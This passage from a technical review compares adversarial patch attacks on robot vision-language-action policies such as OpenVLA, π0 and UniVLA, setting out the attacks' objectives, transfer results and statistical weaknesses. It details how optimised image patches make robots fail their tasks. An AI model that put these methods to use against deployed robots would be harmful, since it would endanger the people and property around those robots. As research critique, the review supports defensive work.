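Larger patches did more damage. In the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the BridgeData V2 patch that holds the first axis at zero. The average failure rate was 72.4% when the patch covered 3% of the image, 89.1% at 5%, 92.4% at 7% and 93.6% at 10%, compared with 23.5% without a patch. Most of the gain from enlarging the patch came between 3% and 5%. A square that covers 5% of a picture is more than a fifth as wide as the picture, so anyone watching the camera feed would notice it.

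The team also tested four defences that process the image before it reaches the model:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer shades for each colour, down to eight per channel at the strongest setting.
- Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Gaussian noise adds a small random change to every pixel, to drown out a carefully computed pattern.

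Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack gets past most of these defences. That is plausible, since researchers proposed these methods against faint perturbations spread over the whole picture. A patch can use strong colours and shapes many pixels wide, which survive a mild blur or a little noise. Stronger processing removes more of the patch but also blurs the objects the robot has to grasp, so the robot's failure rate with the patch should be compared with its failure rate under the same processing without the patch. Wang and colleagues measured both rates. They did not design the patches to withstand these defences, and an attacker who included the processing in the optimisation would probably do better.

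### Patches that look like robot joints

Some of the finished patches looked much like the joints of a robot arm, although none of the objectives mentions the robot's appearance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data is responsible. Such models often learn from one robot, filmed from a few camera positions, so they may rely heavily on how that robot looks from those positions. A pattern resembling a joint would then be an efficient way to mislead them. As remedies, the team proposes training on scenes with several robots, or using the known structure of the arm to rule out impossible joint positions.

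What a patch looks like to a person is weak evidence of what a network detects, so Wang, Xu and Li looked at the features inside OpenVLA's vision encoder. A UADA patch changed the features mainly where the patch was, and made them similar to those the encoder normally produces for the robot. They call this a "phantom robot". When they put an ordinary image of a second arm into the scene instead of a patch, OpenVLA failed in 93% to 99% of episodes, compared with 22% to 47% in clean scenes.

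They also added a penalty to UADA for disturbing the features of the real robot. As the penalty grew, the attack weakened until it did no more harm than random noise. They take this as a sign that disturbing these features contributes to the attack. The result is consistent with that, but a heavy penalty on almost any kind of disturbance would weaken an attack. A similar penalty on the features of the table or the bowl would have been a useful comparison.

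If the explanation by restricted views is right, patches should be specific to the robot in the training images. Wang and colleagues call their own patches model-specific. But BridgeData V2 shows a WidowX arm and LIBERO simulates a Franka arm, and the revised UADA patch transferred from one to the other without any loss. Either the patch imitates something that many arms have in common, or the resemblance matters less than it seems. Fu and colleagues argue for the first possibility, because a model controlling any arm has to find that arm in the picture before it can plan a movement.

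## UPA-RFAS: one patch on related and unrelated policies

The patches that made OpenVLA fail in every episode had little effect on LLaRA, a policy with a different design. Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, to work even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's weights, architecture or training data, and presented it at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026. The attacker computes a single patch on OpenVLA, with the same pattern for every frame and task, then uses it unchanged on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. It did a lot of damage to OpenVLA-OFT, which is closely related to OpenVLA, and very little to π0.

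### Shifting features instead of actions

UADA and the related objectives act on the commands that OpenVLA outputs. Their gradient runs back through OpenVLA's action tokens and its whole language model, so the patch can come to depend on quirks of parts that the victim doesn't have. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 all begin by turning the picture into visual features, so Lu and colleagues attack those features instead. The first term of their objective is the feature displacement,

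$$\mathcal{L}_1=\big\|f_s(\tilde x)-f_s(x)\big\|_1 ,$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate's vision encoder together with its projector, $x$ is the clean frame and $\tilde x$ the patched one. The attacker tries to make this distance as large as possible and doesn't need to know the correct command. Work on image classifiers supports the choice, since attacks on middle layers transferred better there than attacks on the last layer.

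### A bound on how far the victim's features move

Shifting the surrogate's features only helps if the victim's features shift too. Lu and colleagues assume that one matrix $A$ converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, apart from a remainder $e$:

$$f_v(x)=f_s(x)A+e(x).$$

They also assume that adding the patch changes the remainder by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $\Delta z$ for the shift in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ for the shift in the victim's. Subtracting the clean frame from the patched one gives $\Delta g=\Delta z\,A+\Delta e$. Multiplying by $A$ leaves a vector at least $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ times as long as before, where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the matrix's smallest singular value. The remainder can then cancel at most $\varepsilon$ of the result, so

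$$\|\Delta g\|\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon .$$

The proof is correct, but the guarantee is only useful if $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is large enough. Take features with just two components and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ignoring the remainder, a surrogate shift of 10 along the first axis moves the victim's features by 10, while the same shift along the second axis moves them by 0.1. The smallest singular value is 0.01, so the bound guarantees a movement of only $0.1-\varepsilon$ in both cases, and nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or more. The optimiser has no access to $A$, so it pushes along whichever axis moves the surrogate furthest, which may be the second.

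Lu and colleagues support the assumption with two measurements. Canonical correlation analysis finds directions in the two feature spaces along which the models' features vary together, and the leading correlations were close to 1. A linear regression on the surrogate's features explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features ($R^2 \approx 0.654$). Lu and colleagues don't name the victim model.

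These figures suggest that the two models have much in common, but they don't show that $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is large, because it depends on the worst-matched direction and the leading correlations describe the best-matched ones. Correlation also ignores scale. In the two-axis example without a remainder, the victim's second component is always a hundredth of the surrogate's, so both correlations and $R^2$ are 1, yet the smallest singular value is 0.01. In the real measurement, the unexplained 35% of the variance falls into the remainder, and Lu and colleagues report no limit on how much a patch can change it.

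The assumption fits π0 especially badly. It requires a square matrix, so both models must represent each tile with the same number of components. OpenVLA's language model uses 4,096 and π0's uses 2,048. Any linear map from the larger space to the smaller one sends some shifts to zero, and the bound guarantees nothing for those shifts.

A large shift in the victim's features may not make the task fail. The language model and the action head turn those features into a command, which may not depend on the direction in which the patch shifts the features. A slightly wrong command may also be harmless if the next one corrects it. The bound only covers distances between features, so experiments are needed to determine whether the robot drops the can.

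### Direction, hardening, attention and meaning

UPA-RFAS adds four more parts to the feature displacement. The *contrastive term* concerns the direction of the shift:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are the features of frame $i$ without and with the patch, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. The fraction is close to 1 when a clean frame resembles its own patched version much more than it resembles the patched versions of other frames. The attacker maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, which makes the fraction small. With two frames, the loss starts near zero, reaches 0.69 when a clean frame resembles both patched frames equally, and rises further when it resembles the other frame's patched version more than its own.

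Cosines ignore a vector's length, so this term controls the direction of the shift while the displacement term controls its size. Lu and colleagues expect it to favour directions that many frames share, and expect different models to share those directions too. The formula does favour directions shared across frames, but it includes only the surrogate's features, so it doesn't imply that other models share them.

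The *inner hardening step* imitates an adversarially trained surrogate. Such surrogates often improve transfer between image classifiers, but training a large robot model that way would cost too much. For each frame, Lu and colleagues instead compute faint noise $\sigma$ that undoes as much of the patch's effect on the features as possible. They then improve the patch with the noise in place:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,J\big(x+\sigma^\ast,\delta\big),\qquad \sigma^\ast=\arg\min_{\|\sigma\|_\infty\le r}J\big(x+\sigma,\delta\big),$$

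where $J$ combines the displacement and contrastive terms and $r$ keeps the noise invisible. The patch should end up relying on shifts that small changes to the picture can't cancel. But OpenVLA's weights stay the same throughout, so the surrogate never acquires the sturdier features that real adversarial training produces.

The *attention loss* works inside OpenVLA's language model, where each word of the instruction divides its visual attention among the picture tokens. If the word "soup" gives 5% of that attention to a group of tiles in the clean frame and 40% once a patch covers them, the patch has gained 35 points. The attacker tries to increase this gain. Lu and colleagues count only the words that attend most strongly to the picture in the clean frame, as a stand-in for the words that matter for the action. They also penalise any attention gained by the rest of the picture. This penalty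 has no effect on a patch that already attracts attention, because the shares add up to 1 and the rest can't gain overall while the patch is gaining. Another term requires the patch's gain to exceed the largest gain of any other tile by a margin.

The *semantic loss* pulls the average feature of the patched tiles towards the model's representations of phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and pushes it away from the representation of the current instruction. This is meant to create a lasting mismatch between the robot's visual input and its instruction.

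### Results on OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues computed one patch on simulated frames, with the OpenVLA copy tuned on LIBERO's Long suite as surrogate, and another on real images from BridgeData V2, with the original OpenVLA. They tested both patches in the LIBERO simulator, even the second, whose results they label "physical". OpenVLA-OFT took part in two forms: a single model trained on all four suites together, which they call OpenVLA-OFT-w, and four models tuned separately, one per suite. The patch covered about 5% of the frame and didn't hide any objects. Each average failure rate comes from 400 episodes, and the "best older patch" is whichever of six UMA, UADA and TMA variants did the most damage:

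| Victim | No patch | Best older patch, simulated images | UPA-RFAS, simulated images | Best older patch, real images | UPA-RFAS, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | 1.75% | 58.75% | 94.25% | 35% | 59.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tuned separately | 3% | 39.25% | 56.5% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| π0 | 8% | 11.5% | 14% | 11% | 16.5% |

OpenVLA failed in 99.5% and 97.25% of episodes with the two UPA-RFAS patches, compared with 23.5% without a patch. UADA had already reached a 100% failure rate on OpenVLA, so the new objective mainly helps against other models.

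Lu and colleagues report no results for a random-noise patch on OpenVLA-OFT or π0, but the weaker, older patches can serve as a rough substitute. With one TMA patch made on real images, OpenVLA-OFT-w failed in only 8.75% of episodes, so the presence of a sticker alone can't explain the 59.75% failure rate with the UPA-RFAS patch. The transfer to OpenVLA-OFT is real and large, though OpenVLA-OFT is closely related to the model used to make the patch.

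Failure rates for the separately tuned models varied widely between suites. Under the patch made on simulated images, the model tuned on Long failed in 97% of episodes, and the other three failed in 43% on average. Without a patch, the rates were 6% and 2%. The patch made on real images also did the most harm on Long, where 73% of episodes failed, compared with an average of 27% on the other suites. The surrogate for the simulated-image patch had learned from the same Long demonstrations as the model it attacked, which may have helped, but the surrogate for the real-image patch had never been tuned on LIBERO. Long tasks also give errors more time to accumulate, so they may be easier to disrupt.

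### Which parts matter

Lu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing one part at a time, computing a new patch on real images and trying it on the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT models. These models fail in 3% of episodes without a patch.

| Version of the attack | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38.5% |
| Without the hardening step | 37.75% |
| Without the attention loss | 37.5% |
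| Without the semantic loss | 36.5% |
| Without the displacement term | 36% |
| Without the contrastive term | 29.25% |
| Without either feature term | 14.25% |

The two feature terms account for nearly all of the patch's effect. Without them, the patch is about as weak as the older ones, which caused between 9.75% and 15.5% of episodes to fail in the same test. Removing them also switches off the hardening step, which uses the same terms. Either term alone restores most of the effect, and the contrastive term restores more than the displacement term. This fits the explanation that the direction of the shift matters more than its size.

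Lu and colleagues conclude that every part strengthens the attack, but the evidence is too weak for the hardening step and the attention and semantic losses. Removing any one of these lowers the failure rate by at most 2 points, while the 95% margin of error for a rate of 38.5% over 400 episodes is almost 5 points. Every removal lowers the rate, but each comparison uses the same complete patch, so if that patch did well by chance, every reduced version would look worse.

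Computing a patch also involves chance, because a new random start gives a different pattern. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for a related attack, which covers a simulated tablecloth with the computed pattern. They computed the pattern from four random starts and tested it on π0.5, the successor to π0. With a plain cloth, π0.5 fails in about 7% of episodes. The pattern raised this failure rate by 39.6 percentage points on average, give or take 6.9. If patches vary anywhere near as much, a comparison of single patches can't detect a gain of one or two points.

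A second experiment casts more doubt on the semantic loss. The full attack uses phrases for both actions and directions. The failure rate was 28.75% with action phrases alone and 25% with direction phrases alone, both lower than the 36.5% with no semantic loss. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of phrase should be used together, but it also means that the wrong phrases can weaken the attack more than leaving the loss out.

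Patch size affects the failure rate more than any of these choices. The failure rate was 20.25% when the patch covered 3% of the frame, 38.5% at 5%, 61% at 7% and 79.25% at 10%. A plain coloured square covering 10% of the frame might also make the robot fail, but Lu and colleagues don't report trying one.

### Is the effect on π0 real?

The effect on π0 is small enough for chance to matter. For a failure rate $p$ measured over $n$ episodes, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 episodes, it is 2.7 points at 8%, 3.4 points at 14% and 3.6 points at 16.5%. The margin for the difference between the clean rate and 14% is

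$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{400}+\frac{0.14\times0.86}{400}}\approx 0.043 .$$

The patch made on simulated images therefore raised the failure rate by 6 ± 4.3 points, and the patch made on real images raised it by 8.5 ± 4.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either increase. The patches caused about 7% and 9% of otherwise successful episodes to fail, respectively, compared with 94% for the strongest result on OpenVLA-OFT-w.

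The advantage over older attacks is less certain. UPA-RFAS leads the best older patch by 2.5 points when the patches are made on simulated images, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, and by 5.5 points when they are made on real images, with a margin of error of 4.8. Chance could also explain why the patch from real images harmed π0 more than the one from simulated images, the reverse of the order on OpenVLA-OFT. The margins are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the episodes were independent and leave out variation between computed patches.

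It is also unclear how much of the effect on π0 comes from the optimised pattern. Liu and colleagues ran the official UPA-RFAS code themselves and compared the result with random patches, again over 400 episodes per condition. Converted to failure rates, their results are:

| Victim | No patch | Random patches | UPA-RFAS patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 10.25% | 27.5% | 36.75% |
| π0.5 | 6% | 13.5% | 16.5% |

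Random patches account for 17 of the 26.5 points by which the failure rate rose on π0. The remaining 9 points exceed the margin of error, but the corresponding 3 points on π0.5 don't. The control isn't perfectly matched, because the random patches differed between the two cameras and were each 30% larger in area than the UPA-RFAS patch, which was the same in both views. If larger patches do more harm, this comparison understates what the optimisation adds. The failure rates are higher than in the original study, perhaps because Liu and colleagues showed the patch to both cameras and placed it at random, so that it could cover an object the robot needed. They also used a differently trained π0.

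Wang, Xu and Li's patch had a limited effect on π0, even though they seem to have computed it on π0 itself, using the Spatial suite. The failure rate rose from 5% to 47% on Spatial, from 7% to 15% on Goal and from 15% to 30% on Long, but fell from 5% to 3% on Object. When they applied the same method to OpenVLA, every episode failed in all four suites. The weak result on π0 may therefore have less to do with the change of model than it seems. Shifting visual features may be a poor way to disrupt this policy, even for an attacker who has its weights.

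π0 is still vulnerable to patches. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, call its reported resistance to them "largely illusory". Their patch sits on the robot's gripper and targets the direction the network computes as it refines random noise into a movement. Attacking only the first refinement step worked better than attacking several and took less computation. With this patch, π0 and π0.5 failed in essentially all the LIBERO tasks they could otherwise solve. The attack uses the internals of the policy it disrupts, so it isn't evidence of transfer from OpenVLA, but it shows that a small patch can make a flow-matching policy fail.

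Transfer to π0 also depends on where the pattern appears. Liu and colleagues adapted the UPA-RFAS objective to their tablecloth. They used OpenVLA-OFT as the surrogate and dropped the attention loss, which doesn't fit that model's design. The failure rate rose from 24.25% with a plain cloth to 74.75% on π0, and from 7.25% to 35.75% on π0.5. The cloth fills 12% to 24% of the main camera's image and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's, far more than a patch does. Three random cloth patterns, matched to a different attack in strength and smoothness, produced average failure rates of 44% on π0 and 13.6% on π0.5. The change of surrogate may also have contributed to the transfer.

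In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed π0.5 their own cloth pattern through one camera at a time, with a plain cloth in the other view. On the Object suite, the policy failed 2% of the time with a plain cloth in both views, 12% with the pattern in the main view only, 25% with it in the wrist view only and 66% with it in both. A clean view from the second camera can evidently protect the policy considerably. Lu and colleagues describe pasting their patch into a single stream of frames and don't discuss the wrist view, so a clean wrist view could partly explain their low rates on π0. It can't be the main reason if their OpenVLA-OFT models also used a wrist camera, as the full version does.

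### Does the patch imitate the robot?

Lu and colleagues consider the robot-like look of UADA patches a sign of overfitting to one robot's appearance, and write that their own UPA-RFAS patch "avoids object mimicry" and transfers better as a result. They base this on how the patches look. Wang, Xu and Li found that a UPA-RFAS patch creates a "phantom robot" in the vision encoder's features, much as a UADA patch does. A patch that looks abstract to a person can thus still produce robot-like features in the model. The two groups computed their own patches and may not have examined the same pattern, but a patch's appearance is a poor guide to why it transfers.

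### Nine runs on a real robot

Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on a physical robot, without using the victim model's internals. They ran a grasping, a placing and a manipulation task three times each, with the patch in different positions. The robot failed the task in all nine runs.

If the runs were independent, nine failures in nine runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate under attack is above about 66%. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the robot fails without the patch, but they show pictures of successful runs, so it could do the tasks at least sometimes. If it normally failed half the time, it would fail all nine runs in about one in 500 sets of nine, or about one in seven if it normally failed 80% of the time.

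Lu and colleagues also report no trials with a harmless print of the same size, and they don't name the robot or the victim model. If the victim was a fine-tuned OpenVLA, the test provides little evidence about unrelated policies. They describe the test as qualitative, and it is best seen as showing that such a failure can happen.

### Can smooth motion absorb the errors?

Patches made on real images did less harm to OpenVLA-OFT than patches made on simulated ones. Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because real recordings contain more clutter, blur and distortion, so a single patch has to work on more varied images. They also suggest that a real robot smooths its trajectory and has some mechanical redundancy, which partly compensate for wrong decisions, whereas in a simulator a wrong decision quickly leads to failure.

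They did not test the second reason, and it can't explain the numbers in their tables. Both patches ran in the same simulator with the same simulated arm, so motors and smoothing did not differ. The images and the surrogate's weights did change, and either could explain the drop from 94.25% to 59.75% on OpenVLA-OFT-w. In the only test on a physical robot, every run failed.

Smoothing may still matter on other machines, depending on the kind of error. Suppose the controller averages the last four commands. If one of them is wrong by 4 centimetres, the arm's target moves by only 1 centimetre. But if the patch stays in view and makes every command wrong by 4 centimetres in the same direction, the average will be wrong by the full 4 centimetres after four steps. Averaging therefore reduces errors that vary from frame to frame but only delays the full effect of those that persist. Mechanical redundancy,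 usually meaning more joints than a task requires, lets an arm reach the same position in several ways, but it doesn't correct a wrong target. A direct test would run the same patch on one arm with smoothing on and off, and compare the commands with the resulting movements.

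## VLA-Hijack: patches that imitate the robot's arm

Many OpenVLA patches look like parts of a robot. Lu and colleagues see this as overfitting, which should make a patch worse at fooling other models. In May 2026, Fu and colleagues disagreed. They think imitating the arm makes a patch transfer, and they designed VLA-Hijack to produce patches that do this. Their patch makes OpenVLA fail almost every time and transfers well to UniVLA, which produces its movements differently, but it does little harm to a third policy, CronusVLA.

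### Why a policy might need to see its own arm

OpenVLA outputs how far the gripper should move from its current position. If the soup can is 30 centimetres along the x-axis and the gripper is at 10, the gripper has to move 20 centimetres forwards. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so it has to estimate the gripper's position from the image. If a patch makes the model estimate the gripper's position as 40 centimetres, the arm moves backwards.

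Fu and colleagues generalise from this to all VLAs, arguing that a model must find its own arm in the image before planning any movement. If so, policies should share the weakness no matter how they produce their commands. The argument is convincing for OpenVLA but weaker for a policy such as π0, which also receives the joint angles. Such a policy could work out its gripper's position from those angles, although it may not have learned to do so.

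### Hiding the real arm and adding a false one

The first objective weakens the features of the real arm. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the arm's pixels in the training frames so the attacker knows which parts of the image to target. A patch in one corner can change how a vision transformer represents the rest of the image, so it doesn't need to cover the arm. The optimiser uses the model's attention to focus on the arm features that matter most.

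The second objective gives the patch arm-like features. One part pulls them towards the language concept of a robotic arm, and the other towards the visual features of real arms. The optimiser alternates between the two parts because using both at once would push the pixels in conflicting directions. In a test on four copies of UniVLA, which fail in about 5% of episodes without a patch, the failure rate rose to 74.25% with alternation and 66.25% with both parts at once. With 400 episodes per condition, that difference is 8 ± 6.3 points.

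Neither objective depends on how the model produces its commands, so VLA-Hijack works on both OpenVLA and UniVLA. UADA steers the probabilities of OpenVLA's action bins, so an attacker can't compute its objective on UniVLA.

### Twelve victims in three families

The 12 victim models were four copies each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, one for each LIBERO suite. In the real-to-sim test, Fu and colleagues computed the patch on BridgeData V2 images with the original OpenVLA, then ran 500 simulated episodes per victim. The table gives average failure rates. The "best older patch" is the TMA variant that attacks all seven numbers of the command, the most damaging of the eight older attacks in this test.

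| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.55% | 5.05% | 8.25% | 12.95% |
| Random noise | 31.85% | 6.85% | 9.55% | 16.08% |
| Plain picture of an arm | 50.05% | 10.3% | 10% | 23.45% |
| Best older patch | 40.45% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 21.02% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.75% | 73.5% | 17.8% | 63.68% |

The older attacks averaged between 18% and 21%, less than the plain picture of an arm. VLA-Hijack's average of 63.68% is about three times as high, but it doesn't describe any of the three model families well. Of the episodes that would otherwise succeed, the patch spoils nearly all of OpenVLA's, about 72% of UniVLA's and only about 10% of CronusVLA's. The effect on CronusVLA is too large to be chance, but it is of the same order as the effect of UPA-RFAS on π0.

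UniVLA's average is also misleading. The failure rates were 93.4% on Spatial, 100% on Object and 82.8% on Long, but only 17.8% on Goal, where the clean rate is 5.2%. If every movement depends on finding the arm, the Goal tasks should be just as vulnerable, because the robot is the same. Even a patch computed on UniVLA's Goal copy made that copy fail in only 63.8% of episodes, while one computed on the Object copy produced a 78% failure rate on Goal. The optimisation evidently doesn't always find the strongest pattern, so the low rate on Goal may be due more to a poor patch than to a policy that can work without seeing its arm.

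Using real images barely weakened the attack. When Fu and colleagues computed the patch on simulated images instead, with OpenVLA's Spatial copy as the surrogate, the averages were 99.9% on OpenVLA, 73.55% on UniVLA and 21.05% on CronusVLA. They call BridgeData V2 the "physical domain", but they ran all the test episodes in the LIBERO simulator, not on a physical robot.

Some of the success on UniVLA may come from tuning. Fu and colleagues tried several weights for the second objective and several schedules for alternating its parts, using the UniVLA copies as victims. The best setting gave 74.25%, while the other weights gave between 64.25% and 70%. The main results are close to the best setting's. An attacker who can't test patches on the victim would have to choose these settings some other way, and might lose up to 10 percentage points.

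### What the three families share

OpenVLA and UniVLA are closely related. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, trace both to Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that combines the DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders with Llama 2. UniVLA has a different action head, so a patch that works on both models does transfer between different designs. But VLA-Hijack acts on the early stages of image processing, which are much the same in both. The result is comparable to the transfer of UPA-RFAS from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT.

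Patches computed on the four UniVLA copies also transferred to OpenVLA, which failed in 78% to 96% of episodes on average, compared with 25.55% without a patch. With the same patches, CronusVLA failed in 14% to 19% of episodes, compared with 8.25% without one. Transfer is therefore strong in both directions between OpenVLA and UniVLA, the two descendants of Prismatic, and weak from either of them to CronusVLA.

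CronusVLA predicts its movements from several frames, while OpenVLA uses only the current one. That might help CronusVLA resist the patch, because the real arm moves between frames and the false one stays still. Giving CronusVLA the same frame repeatedly in place of its recent history could test this guess. Fu and colleagues did not include π0, so their results don't show whether arm-like patches affect policies that also receive joint angles.

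### Is it really the arm?

Attention maps suggest that the models concentrate on the robot's arm. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that the vision encoder attends mainly to the arm. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues, who work independently of Wang and colleagues, examined the stage after the vision encoder in OpenVLA. In clean frames, the words of the instruction attended to the arm and other relevant objects. A random-noise patch in the corner hardly changed this, but an adversarial patch drew most of the attention.

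The maps fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. The arm is large and appears in almost every training picture, so a network might attend to it whether or not it uses the arm's position. A patch that attracts attention also takes it away from the can and the basket, and that alone could make the task fail.

A plain picture of an arm is a more direct test because it involves no optimisation. The picture almost doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, from 25.55% to 50.05%, while random noise of the same kind used for the other attacks added only about 6 points. But any recognisable picture may raise the failure rate, since the harmless one that Han and colleagues used as a control added 16 points. If a harmless picture would add as much here, roughly two thirds of the arm picture's effect is unrelated to its showing an arm. The second arm that Wang, Xu and Li put into the scene did far more damage,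 so the size and position of the picture probably matter a great deal.

The plain arm had little effect on the other two families, so a second arm in the picture is evidently not enough to confuse these policies. UniVLA's failure rate was 10.3%, compared with 6.85% under noise, and CronusVLA's was 10%, compared with 9.55%.

When Fu and colleagues removed the objective that weakens the real arm, the failure rate on UniVLA fell to near the level of the weak baselines. They explain that the real arm remains visible and its features override those of the false one. This is consistent with the plain picture's failure on UniVLA, where the false arm also had to compete with an undisturbed real one. Removing either part of the second objective also weakened the attack, but less so.

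But the first objective also disturbs the picture's features in general, and UPA-RFAS lost most of its strength when Lu and colleagues removed its feature terms, none of which involve an arm. Fu and colleagues' comparison tables include only the noise and arm pictures and attacks that act on OpenVLA's commands, so they don't separate the benefit of imitating an arm from the benefit of attacking features. To show that the arm itself matters, Fu and colleagues would need to weaken the features of another region, such as the table or the bowl, by the same amount.

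The near-perfect result on OpenVLA is weak evidence that imitating the arm helps the attack, because UPA-RFAS did almost as well using patches from real images and no imitation objective. VLA-Hijack's result on UniVLA is stronger evidence, but the paper should also have tested a feature-level attack without the arm objectives on the same victim models.

*A rival explanation.* Xu and colleagues propose that the encoder has overfitted to the appearance of robot arms. Robot datasets are small compared with collections of internet pictures, and a fixed camera shows the arm in every frame. Their own attack, EDPA, disturbs the encoder's features and weakens the match between picture and instruction. Its patches came out looking like arms anyway, more so on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than on π0. All three models were vulnerable when the attacker used the victim's own encoder:

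| Victim | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues think π0 resists the patches best because its training included wrist-camera images from the start, which made it less dependent on how an arm looks from a fixed camera. The ranking also fits Fu and colleagues' account, because π0 and the full version of OpenVLA-OFT both receive readings from the robot itself and so don't rely on images alone to find the gripper. In both explanations the arm dominates the features, but they imply different remedies. If the cause is overfitting, more varied training images should remove the weakness. If the cause is that the policy has to find its arm by sight, varied images may help it tell a real arm from a false one, but it will still depend on making that distinction correctly.

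Failure rates can't easily show whether the model mistakes the patch for its gripper or the patch only scrambles the model's features, because the robot fails the task either way. The model's commands would reveal more. If it mistakes the patch for its gripper, moving the patch 10 centimetres to the left should change the next command as if the gripper had moved 10 centimetres to the left. If the patch only scrambles the features, the command should change erratically.

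### Two measurements of the same attack

Wang and colleagues reported that UADA patches computed on BridgeData V2 made OpenVLA fail in every simulated episode. Fu and colleagues ran the same test and got failure rates of 28.4% to 49.4% on the four suites, barely above random noise. The disagreement extends to other attacks. These are the averages over OpenVLA's four LIBERO copies:

| Patch | Wang and colleagues (2025 version) | Fu and colleagues |
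|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 25.55% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 31.85% |
| UADA on three axes, simulated images | 100% | 97.15% |
| UADA on one axis, simulated images | 99.8% | 39% |
| UPA, simulated images | 89.7% | 48.85% |
| UADA on three axes, real images | 100% | 35.85% |
| UADA on one axis, real images | 96.8% | 35.5% |
| UPA, real images | 70.7% | 35.55% |
| TMA on three axes, real images | 86.6% | 38.45% |

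Gaps of 35 to 64 points over 2,000 episodes are too large to be chance. Fu and colleagues must have had a working version of UADA, since the three-axis attack did almost as well for them on simulated images as it did for Wang and colleagues. Other groups have reproduced that result. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that follows the released settings, reports a 100% failure rate on all four suites. Xu and colleagues measured failure rates between 92.5% and 99.6%, compared with 12% to 48.1% without a patch. All of these confirmations used simulated images, so they don't settle the real-to-sim result.

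A patch's position in the image can change the result a lot. When Pang and colleagues placed patches at random, even plain noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 31.25% to about 51%. Wang and colleagues used a fixed, unobstructive spot for each suite, and noise added only 5 points. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, noise added about 6 points, so their patch probably sat somewhere similarly harmless, although an optimised pattern may be more sensitive to position than noise is.

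Both groups used the original OpenVLA as the surrogate for real images and its four LIBERO copies as victims. The clean failure rates they reported are within about 5 points of each other on every suite, so the victims are unlikely to differ much. For simulated images, Wang and colleagues used the Long copy as the surrogate, while Fu and colleagues used the Spatial copy. This difference may help explain the gaps for UPA and one-axis UADA, but it doesn't affect the tests with real images.

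Fu and colleagues cite the 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' study, which used the older formula for UADA. That can't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results, because the 2024 results on real images were also far above what Fu and colleagues measured, for UPA and one-axis TMA as well as UADA.

Wang and colleagues optimised each patch for 2,000 rounds, while Fu and colleagues describe runs of 500, with the same number of updates per round and slightly smaller batches. If the older attacks also got the shorter schedule, their patches received a quarter of the updates and perhaps a sixth of the images. This could matter most for real images, which vary more than simulated ones and may need longer runs to yield a pattern that works on all of them. Longer runs take a lot of computing time. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*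 reports that a single UADA patch takes about 15 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics chip. Fu and colleagues did find that the older attacks stopped improving after about 100 rounds, but that was on victim models from the other two families.

Two other reruns suggest that a UADA patch computed from real images can do more harm than Fu and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues' patch raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT-w from 1.75% to 35%. Pang and colleagues' patch raised the failure rate of π0.5 from 3.4% to 17.1%, while noise raised it only to 5.4%. A patch that has this effect on other models would probably raise the failure rate of OpenVLA's own LIBERO copies by more than the 10 points in Fu and colleagues' rerun.

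A perfect 100% is also open to doubt. Xu and colleagues computed EDPA on the base version of OpenVLA and tested it on the fine-tuned copies, and the average failure rate fell from 100% to 75%. EDPA is a different attack, but the drop shows that a change of weights can weaken a patch that otherwise causes failure every time. To reach 100%, UADA would have to survive both that change and a change of images without weakening at all. Most likely, the older patches in Fu and colleagues' test were weaker than they could have been, and the true real-to-sim strength of UADA on OpenVLA is somewhere between the two reports. Running Wang and colleagues' finished patch in Fu and colleagues' simulator would be the quickest way to find out, because it would separate differences in making the patch from differences in testing it.

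The outcome affects how much VLA-Hijack improves on UADA. If UADA's failure rate on OpenVLA were 100%, its average over the 12 victims would rise from 18.68% to at least 40%, cutting VLA-Hijack's lead from 45 points to 24 or less. But VLA-Hijack's lead on UniVLA doesn't depend on the disputed tests. On simulated images, where both groups found that UADA worked well on OpenVLA, UADA made UniVLA fail in 18.35% of episodes, compared with 73.55% for VLA-Hijack and 5.05% without a patch.

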